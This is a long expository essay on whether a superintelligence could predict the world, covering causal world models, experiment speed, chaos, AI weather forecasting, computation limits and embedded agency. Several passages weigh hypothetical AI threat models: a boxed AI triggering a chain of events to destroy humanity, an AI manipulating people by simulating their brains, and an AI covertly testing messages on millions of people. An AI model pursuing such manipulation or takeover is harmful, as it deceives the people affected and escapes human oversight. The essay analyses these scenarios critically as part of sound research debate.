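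Their method offers the agent a choice of goals. Suppose an action works 70 percent of the time. The agent will try it 100 times, but must first choose to aim for either at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. A good agent picks "more than $k$" when $k$ is 50 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 90. The value of $k$ at which it switches gives an estimate of the probability, even if the agent has never stated one.

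The result does not apply to agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues construct one that always acts perfectly but whose choices reveal nothing about the probabilities of moving between states. They also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The method recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment even though every agent failed completely at some goals, so the strictest assumption may matter less in practice.

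Two papers relax the assumptions further. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments they can only partly see. Acting randomly doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment, although the model that others can extract from it is less accurate. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent do well on average. Nayebi proves that an agent which sees only part of its environment needs a memory that distinguishes histories calling for different predictions, but doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover the underlying probabilities in this case.

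Nayebi also places these results on Pearl's hierarchy. If choosing an action counts as an intervention, a capable agent must approximately know the effects of its actions. But even an agent that performs perfectly needn't be able to answer counterfactual questions. Nor does a capable agent need to know how two things it observes at the same moment affect each other.

So the theorems support a limited version of the claim that an AI "understands causality", but they don't show that any existing system does. To find out, people have to test a system on interventions it hasn't seen, and success would be evidence only about the kinds of situation tested. The theorems also don't show that the agent uses its causal model to plan, only that its behaviour contains the information in that model.

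These results also count against the idea of an all-powerful machine, because if an agent can't act reliably without a good model, its power is limited by what it can learn. Richens and Everitt note that when the training data don't determine what causes what, no amount of training will produce a robust agent. Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent will have to do some of its learning while it acts, and that this learning can go no faster than the world responds.

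### How fast a machine could experiment

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, based an argument on this limit in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on the blog The Technium. The title is his name for the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears one day in 2045, and says "not much" would happen the next day. He argues that nobody can work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because it doesn't contain enough data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider. Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science, but not overnight.

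Suppose a project takes ten years, with eight spent thinking and two spent waiting for experiments. A machine that thinks a hundred times faster would finish the thinking in about a month, but the project would still take just over two years. That is 4.8 times faster than before, and faster thinking alone could not make it more than five times faster.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a related argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds when other things are scarce. Amodei asks the same about extra intelligence and lists five factors that limit its returns.

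- Speed of the outside world: cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Need for data: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity: some systems are so unpredictable that even a very powerful AI would do only slightly better than people and computers do now.
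- Constraints from humans: laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials slow down even good ideas.
- Physical laws: transistors packed too densely on a chip stop working reliably, for instance.

Amodei is still much more optimistic than Kelly, and guesses that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because researchers have to repeat some experiments and redesign some equipment a minimum number of times, and each round takes a while. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because researchers can work on a great many problems at once.

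Speeding up the ten-year project above by more than five times requires shortening the two years of waiting. Most replies to Kelly describe ways to do this.

A higher intelligence might need fewer experiments because it chooses them better. *Think Twice* (2013), a direct response to Kelly, suggests it might need ten where a lesser intelligence would need a thousand. These numbers are only an illustration, but the saving can be that large. If one gene out of 1,000 causes some effect, finding it by switching genes off one at a time could take 999 tests, while switching off half of the remaining candidates each time takes ten. Biology won't always allow this, since a cell with 500 genes switched off would probably die.

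Historical evidence also suggests that thinking has often been the bottleneck. *Think Twice* notes that several ancient civilisations had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight was in 1783. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s. It took them another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

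**Parallel trials.** Laboratory robots already test large numbers of compounds at once. This helps a lot when the tests are independent, but a thousand laboratories still can't find out this year what a drug does over ten years. Smaller effects also take more trials to detect. Twenty trials were plenty to tell a 90 percent chance from a 50 percent chance, but telling 51 percent from 50 would take roughly 20,000. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and that better drugs would get through faster. For example, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

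Engineers can test chips and aircraft in simulation because they already know the relevant mechanisms. AI may make simulators much easier to build, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models that simulate the environments in which AI agents work. But a simulator contains only the causal knowledge that people built into it or that it learned from its training data. Anyone who simulates $X$ and $Y$ has to decide first whether $X$ causes $Y$, and running the simulation can't test that decision. Kelly adds that people have to check a simulation against the real system, and can do so only as fast as that system runs.

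AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that computation can sometimes replace experiments. It does in a short time what used to take months of laboratory work. But it learned to do this from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

In a natural experiment, circumstances have already divided people into groups much as a researcher would. In London in 1854, two companies supplied water to houses on the same streets, but only one drew it from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage. The physician John Snow counted 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among that company's customers and 37 among the other's. Neighbours had ended up with different companies for reasons that had little to do with their health, so the comparison was almost as good as an experiment. Existing records probably contain many cases like this that nobody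 has noticed, and a machine that could read all of them would find more, though not one for every question.

How far these methods could go is an open question. A reply to Amodei on the forum LessWrong, *dario amodei machines of loving grace*, asks how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. This is a fair objection to any fixed limit, and Amodei also expects intelligence to find ways around many of them over time. But in the scenario Kelly was attacking, an AI transforms technology within days, which would require it to get around nearly all the bottlenecks at once, and before it had run many experiments.

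Recent progress fits this view. Genewein and colleagues list feats such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and finding and confirming nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. In software, an experiment means running the code, which often takes seconds.

Some experiments on people are almost as quick. A company can show two versions of a message to randomly chosen visitors to its website and learn within hours which one gets more clicks. An AI that talks to millions of people could run such tests all the time, as long as people didn't notice and change their behaviour. Learning what would swing a national election is much slower, because a country holds one only every few years and circumstances differ each time.

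## Why small errors in measurement limit foresight

A machine that had learned every relevant cause would still need to measure the present state of the world, and every measurement is slightly wrong. Often the error hardly matters because it stays small. A clock that is a minute slow today will still be about a minute slow tomorrow. But in a chaotic system, small errors in the starting state grow exponentially, so even a forecaster who knows the exact laws can predict only a short way ahead.

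### The prediction horizon

Simple arithmetic can produce chaos. One example starts with a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with $4x(1-x)$. Starting from 0.3 gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943. The rule is deterministic, but a small error in the starting number doubles at each step on average. Starting from 0.300001 gives almost the same numbers at first, but after about twenty steps the two sequences no longer resemble each other.

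The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the average rate of this growth. An initial error $\delta_0$ grows to about $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$ after time $t$, while the error is still small. A system is chaotic if $\lambda$ is positive and the system stays within a limited range, as $x$ does here. In this example the error doubles at each step, so $\lambda$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 per step.

Let $\Delta$ be the largest error a forecaster can tolerate before a long-run average would do just as well. The forecast reaches that point at the time $T$ when $\delta_0 e^{\lambda T} = \Delta$. Solving for $T$ gives the prediction horizon:

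$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

Because the horizon grows with the logarithm of precision, measuring $k$ times more precisely adds only $(\ln k)/\lambda$ to it, however long it was before. In the example, a thousandfold gain in precision adds ten steps and a millionfold gain adds twenty.

Chaos doesn't always limit forecasts, because $\lambda$ can be tiny. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (Heninger and Johnson, AI Impacts, 2023) gives the example of the Earth's mantle. Its slow flow may be chaotic, but errors probably take at least 100,000 years to grow much. Earthquakes are hard to predict for other reasons, such as the difficulty of measuring conditions inside a fault.

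### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how far ahead one can predict the motion of a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has a radius $R$ of 2 cm, and the gap $L$ between any two disks is 5 cm.

1. The ball approaches a disk along a line that passes the disk's centre at a distance $b$. It hits the disk at an angle $\theta$, where $b = R\sin\theta$.
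2. If the ball is really a tiny distance $db$ to one side, the angle changes by $d\theta = db/(R\cos\theta)$.
3. The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so its new direction changes by twice as much, $2\,d\theta$.
4. The ball then travels at least $L$ before it reaches another disk. By that time the expected path and the real one are at least $2L\,d\theta = 2L\,db/(R\cos\theta)$ apart. Since $\cos\theta$ is never more than 1, the error has grown by a factor of at least $2L/R$, which is 5.

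After $N$ bounces the error is at least $5^N$ times as large as at the start. Suppose the player knows the ball's position to within the width of an atom, or $10^{-10}$ m. After twelve bounces, the error could have grown by a factor of about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of a disk might miss it.

Counted per bounce, $\lambda$ is at least $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. With a tolerated error of 2 cm, the formula gives these horizons:

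| Precision of the starting position | Longest possible horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres (a hair's width) | 3.3 bounces |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 bounces |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 bounces |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom's width) | 11.9 bounces |

The last row is a million times more precise than the first and buys about nine more bounces.

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means that measuring the ball's position more precisely would make its velocity uncertain. That limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram steel ball, the principle would allow a precision of around $10^{-17}$ m, ten million times finer than an atom's width. But this extra precision would add only ten bounces, for a total of about 22, and the jostling of atoms in the ball and the disks would probably ruin the forecast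 sooner.

Outside influences also limit how far ahead a system can be predicted. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an online essay, describes the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe is enough to make the paths of molecules in a box of gas unpredictable after about fifty collisions. The gravity of people standing near a billiard table does the same to ideal billiard balls after six or seven. A predictor would therefore have to know about everything in the universe to predict the molecules' paths in even one box of gas.

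A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that a calculation about a table with no player can't show a limit on how well anyone can play. The objection is fair, and Heninger also mentions that professionals mostly keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table.

### Lorenz's two results about weather

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described chaos in 1963, using a model with only three equations. The horizon formula applies to this model, so a forecaster could predict as far ahead as desired by making the starting error small enough. This may not be possible for the real atmosphere. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that Lorenz found in 1969 that a fluid moving on many scales at once may have a fixed horizon that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

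In weather forecasting, errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. Errors in the position of a low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in its individual clouds double sooner, and errors in the small eddies below the clouds double sooner still. A finer measurement removes one error but leaves a smaller one that grows faster.

Palmer illustrates this with a weather model that can forecast low-pressure systems seven days ahead. Its builders halve the size of its grid boxes, but errors at the newly visible scale grow twice as fast, so they gain only three and a half days. The next halving gains half as much again. If they continued forever, they would reach

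$$7\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\dots\right) = 14 \text{ days}.$$

In ordinary chaos, each halving of the measurement error extends the forecast by the same amount of time, but in weather each halving adds less than the last, and the total never passes two weeks. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether this limit is an exact property of the equations of fluid flow. The recent AI proofs that those equations can break down don't settle how errors spread in ordinary weather.

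*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how tiny errors in detailed simulations scramble the pattern of storm clouds within 6 to 12 hours. The errors then spread outwards, partly as waves, and after about two weeks they affect even the largest weather patterns. Forecasters haven't reached this limit yet. Today's measurement errors are large enough to disturb the big weather systems directly, and the butterfly effect dominates only when errors fall to about 10 percent of their present size. According to one estimate, a tenfold improvement would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics from nine or ten days to about 15.

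### AI models forecast well but get the limits wrong

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather and mostly don't solve the equations of physics. They beat the best physics-based models on many measures for up to ten days ahead, and *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Few people expected this. An older estimate was that forecasting from past data alone would require about $10^{30}$ years of records. It assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day that closely matched today, whereas neural networks learn general rules for how weather changes. The failure of that estimate is a good reason to distrust confident claims that something can never be predicted.

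AI weather models are badly wrong about how small errors grow. In the first test of this, reported in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran five forecasts whose starting states differed by about a thousandth of today's measurement error. In a physics-based model, the differences grew rapidly within hours. In the AI model Pangu-Weather, they grew no faster than large differences do, and after three days their energy was about 100,000 times too small. If Pangu-Weather were right about this, better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

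Their 2026 study covered six AI models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically realistic way. In some, errors did not grow fast, and in others they did so only because of numerical noise. In two of them, the fast growth disappeared when the researchers ran the model on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. Chen and colleagues tested four models that each produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread realistically to larger scales, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth poorly.

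In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace both the accuracy of AI weather models and their missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They trained AI models on a simplified atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A model that saw only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, but its Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small errors grow, was about eight times too small. A model with the same design that saw everything had realistic error growth, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves forward one hour at a time does so for only 2.0 days.

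A forecaster who cares about large-scale events can sometimes do better by ignoring small ones and learning only their average effect. More data would never make an ideal predictor less accurate, because it could disregard whatever didn't help. When extra data does lower accuracy, the cause is a weakness in present methods, but this is still evidence against the idea that good prediction requires near-complete knowledge of the surroundings.

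Laplace's demon knew the past as well as the future. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a model to run backwards. Its reconstructions of earlier weather were useful up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for the forward version's forecasts.

Better AI design may not remove the ceiling on predictability. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Turbulence Physics Governs a Scaling Law for the Machine-Learning Predictability Ceiling*, studied fluid flowing past a solid obstacle. They attribute the loss of accuracy over time to the turbulence itself rather than the model's design.

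### Skilful forecasts a month ahead

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, to forecast weather from 2020 that had already been recorded. For each starting time, they compared the forecast with the real weather, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again. The final changes were about as large as ordinary measurement errors.

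Across 732 starting times, the average error ten days ahead fell by 86 percent. Optimising the starting state over a longer period for 61 of those times produced forecasts that remained useful for 27.5 days, and some skill was still detectable at 33 days.

This method can't forecast next month's weather, because it needs next month's weather as an input. Some of the changes to the starting states also seem to compensate for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error four days ahead fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. To extend the forecasts beyond two weeks, they had to switch to 64-bit arithmetic, because longer forecasts needed finer adjustments to the starting states.

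Vonich and Hakim argue that if small errors destroyed all predictability within two weeks, no starting state should give a skilful forecast for a month. They suspect that small-scale errors affect large weather patterns only weakly. That may be right, but GraphCast lacks the fast error growth that is supposed to cause the limit. In such a model, carefully chosen changes to the starting state can keep a forecast close to the real weather for longer than any measurement of the real atmosphere could. The result weakens the case that the two-week limit is a law of nature, but it doesn't give a forecaster, human or machine, a way to find the right starting state in time.

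### What stays predictable

Many averages remain predictable in a chaotic system. In the arithmetic example, knowing the starting number to six decimal places isn't enough to predict the hundredth number. But for almost any starting number, about 20 percent of the numbers in a long sequence will be below 0.1. Similarly, a forecaster can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but can say that July will be warmer than January.

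Forecasters can also often tell how uncertain they are. Weather services typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. The faster these forecasts spread apart, the less predictable the atmosphere is at that time. Palmer notes that relief agencies now send supplies once the forecast probability of a disaster passes a threshold they have set in advance, so they can act usefully without knowing whether the disaster will happen.

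*Superintelligence is not omniscience* mentions two cases in which even the averages are unpredictable. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics change unpredictably over time. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into different patterns of behaviour depending on how it starts, so a tiny error can lead a forecaster to expect the wrong pattern. Some regularities may still hold in these cases, such as the way turbulent fluids divide their energy between large and small eddies. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find more of these regularities than people have.

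### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson also suggest, more tentatively, that chaos makes some human behaviour impossible to predict. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects the evidence, which is strongest for small parts of the nervous system:

- Single neurons from several animals can fire regularly or chaotically, depending on conditions.
- In one network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds.
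- The retina responds regularly to a slowly flashing light, but chaotically once the light flashes more than 15 times a second.
- In rabbits, the part of the brain that processes smell is normally chaotic and becomes regular when the rabbit recognises a smell.

The evidence for chaos in whole brains is much weaker. Electrical recordings from the scalp are clearly chaotic during an epileptic seizure, when uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. For normal brain activity, researchers disagree about whether the recordings show chaos or noise. Heninger and Johnson write that the answer is "less clear than we had hoped".

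They nevertheless say that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate possible copy would stop matching the original within a second. This seems to confuse the time an error takes to double with the time until the forecast fails. If someone could measure the state of a brain during a seizure to one part in a million, the error would have to double about twenty times before the forecast failed. That would take 6 to 10 seconds, so the forecast would still be far too short for planning a person's week.

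A person's behaviour may be much easier to predict than the activity of each neuron. In Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain*, researchers recorded activity inside the brains of twenty people for 3 to 12 days. They found stable states that predicted behaviour, separated by chaotic bursts when the behaviour changed. This fits Heninger and Johnson's view that brains can be both chaotic and predictable, and gives little support to the idea that people are unpredictable in general.

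Heninger and Johnson infer that a superintelligence might be unable to manipulate people by simulating their brains and testing what works. It would then have to rely on general knowledge of how people behave. Con artists already do this, so the argument doesn't rule out the most common method of manipulation.

*Superintelligence is not omniscience* also raises the possibility that brains need chaos for some of their abilities, which might make those abilities hard to reproduce on a computer. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational study suggesting that chaos could help the brain estimate probabilities. A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replied that a random number generator could do anything useful that chaos does. If so, chaos in the brain is not an obstacle to building a superintelligence.

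### Does chaos keep machines near the human level?

Heninger and Johnson mainly argue that many skills depend on prediction, and that chaos limits how well anyone can predict. Near that limit, more intelligence helps little. They compare three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a machine can't do better. In chess, machines have been far better than people for decades. In pinball, neither people nor machines can plan more than a few bounces ahead.

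Heninger and Johnson apply this to a kind of story that circulates among people who worry about AI. An AI locked in a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with the AI destroying humanity. Heninger and Johnson call such plans ridiculous. They are right about this version, because it depends on a long series of small effects in which errors grow, and the AI can't step in to correct them.

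A common reply to the argument from chaos is that if chaos is everywhere and planning needs prediction, planning should be nearly impossible for people too. Yet people build cities and fly to the Moon. To show that a machine could do little better than people, one would have to show that people have already found almost all the predictable structure in the world. Human science would then be nearly finished, which hardly anyone believes. A capable planner can also avoid plans that depend on chaotic events, or change a system so that it is no longer chaotic.

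This reply counters the claim that chaos would keep a superintelligence close to the human level, but the pinball calculation and Berry's electron still very strongly support the claim that a superintelligence would not be omniscient. Even Heninger and Johnson doubt that people helped by narrower AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

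Predicting even slightly further ahead can be a big advantage. In a contest to predict where the pinball will go, a player who can see 12 bounces ahead would easily beat one who can see only three, although the first player would need a million times the precision. Nobody knows how big the advantage would be in an economy or a war. These systems have so many interacting parts that researchers struggle to show whether they are chaotic at all, let alone measure how fast errors in them grow.

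## How much computation prediction needs

Even if a forecaster had measured everything exactly, it would still have to calculate what happens next. The number of calculations can grow so fast that no physically possible computer could finish them.

A complete traffic forecast for 300 road junctions, each either jammed or clear at eight tomorrow morning, gives a probability to every combination of jams. Each junction doubles the number of combinations, so there are $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms.

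### What physics allows

Physicists have worked out limits that apply to any computer, whoever designs it. The last column below shows how each limit applies to the junction table, assuming one bit or one operation per entry.

| Limit | Value | Cost of filling in $2^{300}$ entries |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer (1961): least energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature | $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules | $6 \times 10^{69}$ joules, or about $5 \times 10^{25}$ times what the Sun emits in its lifetime |
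| Bremermann (1962): most bits a kilogram of matter can process per second | $1.4 \times 10^{50}$ | $5 \times 10^{32}$ years for one kilogram |
| Lloyd (2000): most operations a kilogram can perform per second | $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ | $10^{32}$ years for one kilogram |

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid it, but the speed limits would still apply. Lloyd's computer would have to turn its whole mass into energy and would run at around a billion degrees. Even a computer with the mass of the Earth, working at Lloyd's limit, would need about 20 million years to fill in the table. Lloyd also calculated that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could store about $10^{31}$ bits, enough for a table covering 103 junctions.

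These limits are far above present technology. A current AI chip performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, and Lloyd's limit is more than $10^{35}$ times higher. But if each added junction doubles the work, reaching that limit would add fewer than 120 junctions to the largest table a machine could fill in a given time.

Hardly anyone needs the full table. If the junctions lie along one road and each depends directly only on the one before it, 599 numbers describe the whole system: one for the first junction and two for each of the others. If they form a grid of 15 by 20 streets and each interacts only with its neighbours, a program can sweep across the grid while keeping track of only the 15 junctions at the edge of the part it has finished. This takes about 20 million steps, or less than a second on a laptop. The program can skip the full table and still give an exact answer because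 distant junctions affect each other only through the junctions between them.

### Processes without shortcuts

A forecaster can sometimes skip the steps between now and the time being predicted. For example, an astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in 100 years without calculating its position on every day until then. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later states with much less work than going through all the steps in between.

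Wolfram's examples are rows of black and white cells that change by a fixed rule. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Starting from one black cell, anyone can find the colour of a given cell after a million steps by comparing two binary numbers of about 20 digits. Under rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if the cell itself and its right neighbour were both white, and otherwise takes the opposite colour to its left neighbour. This rule is hardly more complicated, but from the same start, the sequence of colours in the middle cell looks random. Finding that cell's colour after a million steps by simulation takes about 500 billion updates. Wolfram conjectures that there is no real shortcut, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling the question.

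If many natural processes are like rule 30, even a superintelligence could not predict them without simulating every step. But irreducibility doesn't limit how fast the steps can be simulated, so a computer that takes a nanosecond per step can run far ahead of a natural process that takes a second per step. Weather services already simulate days of weather in much less than a day.

### Questions that no method always answers

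Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a tester existed, somebody could write a program that runs the tester on itself, then loops forever if the result is "stops" and stops if the result is "loops". Either way, the tester would be wrong. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable.

Physical systems can have the same property. Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 that a single particle moving through a suitably shaped three-dimensional landscape can imitate any computer. The digits of the particle's position serve as the computer's memory, and the motion shifts them by stretching and folding space. Even someone who knew the starting position exactly would have no general method for telling whether the particle will ever reach a given region. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and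 Francisco Presas constructed a steady flow of a frictionless fluid that can do the same. For some specks of dust in the fluid, no algorithm can decide whether the flow will ever carry them into a particular region.

The computation that prediction needs is a different obstacle from chaos, which matters only when the starting state is slightly uncertain. The need for computation is a stronger objection to Laplace's demon than chaos is, but it matters less for ordinary forecasting.

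- The undecidable questions ask whether something will *ever* happen. Whether it will happen by next Tuesday is decidable, because a simulation only has to run until next Tuesday.
- The proofs rule out one method that works in every case. They don't show that any particular case of practical interest is hard.
- The constructions need unlimited precision. In a box one metre wide, measuring to the width of an atom gives only about 33 binary digits for each coordinate. A computer with so small a memory must eventually stop or repeat itself, so its fate is decidable, and in a real box random jostling would soon scramble the digits anyway.

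### A predictor inside the world it predicts

A real predictor is part of its environment, unlike Laplace's demon, which observes the universe from outside. A complete model of that environment would therefore have to include the predictor and the model itself.

A memory can't have a separate state for every possible state of the room that contains it. A memory of $m$ bits can be in $2^m$ different states, and if the rest of the room takes $r$ bits to describe, the whole room can be in $2^{m+r}$ states. A compressed description can still be complete in special cases, as with short programs that print their own text. But no machine can in general predict its own output before producing it, because someone could program it to make that prediction and then output the opposite.

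David Wolpert's *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) makes this argument without assuming any particular physics. His "inference devices" cover anything that observes, predicts or remembers. Each has a setup, which determines the question it answers, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. No such device can answer every question correctly, because either answer to "Will your answer be no?" would be false.

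A second theorem shows that two devices whose setups can be chosen independently can't both be perfect predictors of each other. For example, device A could be asked whether B will answer yes, and B whether A will answer no. A is right only if their answers match, and B is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right. Faster computers or better instruments would not help, and the proof holds even in a deterministic universe without chaos.

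Wolpert's theorems rule out omniscience for anything inside the universe, but they guarantee only that each device fails on *some* questions. An astronomer's computer has almost no effect on Jupiter, so the computer's inability to model itself hardly affects its forecast of Jupiter's orbit. This inability matters much more when the outcome depends on the predictor's own later decisions, or on a rival that is modelling the predictor.

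In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out that theories of intelligence often treat an agent like someone playing a video game, separate from the world on the screen. An agent inside the world is smaller than the world and made of the same parts, so it can't include an exact description of reality among its hypotheses. The error bound for Solomonoff induction assumes that the predictor's hypotheses include the true environment. That assumption is generally false for a predictor inside the world, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold.

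Several attempts to handle self-reference replace certainty with probability. A reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed in 2015, is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to print 1, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The oracle is allowed to answer at random when the true probability is exactly one half. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, so the oracle has made no mistake.

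Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It can also estimate its own future probabilities. For a statement that is true only if the method gives it less than a 50 percent chance, its estimates approach 50 percent. The method stays consistent by predicting such statements no better than it could predict a fair coin toss.

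According to Genewein and colleagues, a more recent framework by Meulemans and colleagues (2025) extends AIXI so that the agent can reason about environments containing other universal agents. All of these proposals show that an embedded predictor can have coherent beliefs about itself, but none is a practical forecasting system. Reflective oracles aren't fully computable, and logical induction is computable but far too slow to use.

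### Gwern's case against arguments from hardness

The technologist Ramez Naam argues that computational difficulty makes a sudden leap to superintelligence unlikely. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet molecules are still hard to simulate because the computation required grows much faster than the size of the molecule. As Gwern reconstructs it, the general argument is that most important tasks are computationally hard, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, earns only slightly larger rewards, and therefore has little effect on the world. *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes nearly every step of this argument.

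Proofs of hardness usually concern exact solutions in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, and the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. Yet researchers have found the shortest route for a list of 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they found a route within 0.0474 percent of the best possible length. Gwern also cites a planning program that took 14.5 seconds to solve a problem with nearly 20 million yes-or-no variables, which have about $2^{20,000,000}$ possible combinations.

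Sometimes it is easier to change a problem than to solve it as it stands. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor to guide it. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that people will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones.

Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, such as one computer being a thousand times faster than another. Gwern argues that better code, specialised chips and more hardware can let one agent solve much larger problems than another. How much larger depends on the problem. With a million times more computing power, an agent can handle an input 1,000 times larger if the work grows with the square of the input size, or 100 times larger if it grows with the cube. If the work doubles with each added variable, the same increase adds only 20 variables,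 and good approximations matter far more than extra hardware.

Small advantages can have large effects. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 476 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. By the usual formula, Komodo would win about 94 percent of games, ignoring draws, but about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Shipping companies have profit margins of only a few percent, so one that removed the last one or two percent of waste from its routes could gain a major advantage over its rivals. Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots would only need better rules of thumb than people have to defeat humanity, not the ability to solve every hard problem quickly.

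Gwern's argument works very well against the claim that hardness keeps AI near the human level, but it doesn't show that hardness never matters. *SAT Algorithms* (2020), a set of lecture notes from an MIT course, mentions that even excellent solvers for logic problems sometimes take exponential time on practical cases. Cryptographers look for problems that are hard in almost every case, so that rules of thumb don't help. A machine trying to read everyone's encrypted messages would face this barrier directly. Gwern replies that spies usually avoid this barrier by stealing keys, tampering with computers in the post or exploiting software bugs. A superintelligence would probably do the same, but it would have to act in the world as well as calculate.

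### Two results from autumn 2026

Arguments from hardness often rely on conjectures. One is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", each involving at most three variables, can all be met at once. According to the hypothesis, there is some constant $c > 0$ such that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest problems with $n$ variables.

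In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. In *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal model found the core algorithm with no human input. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n\,/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

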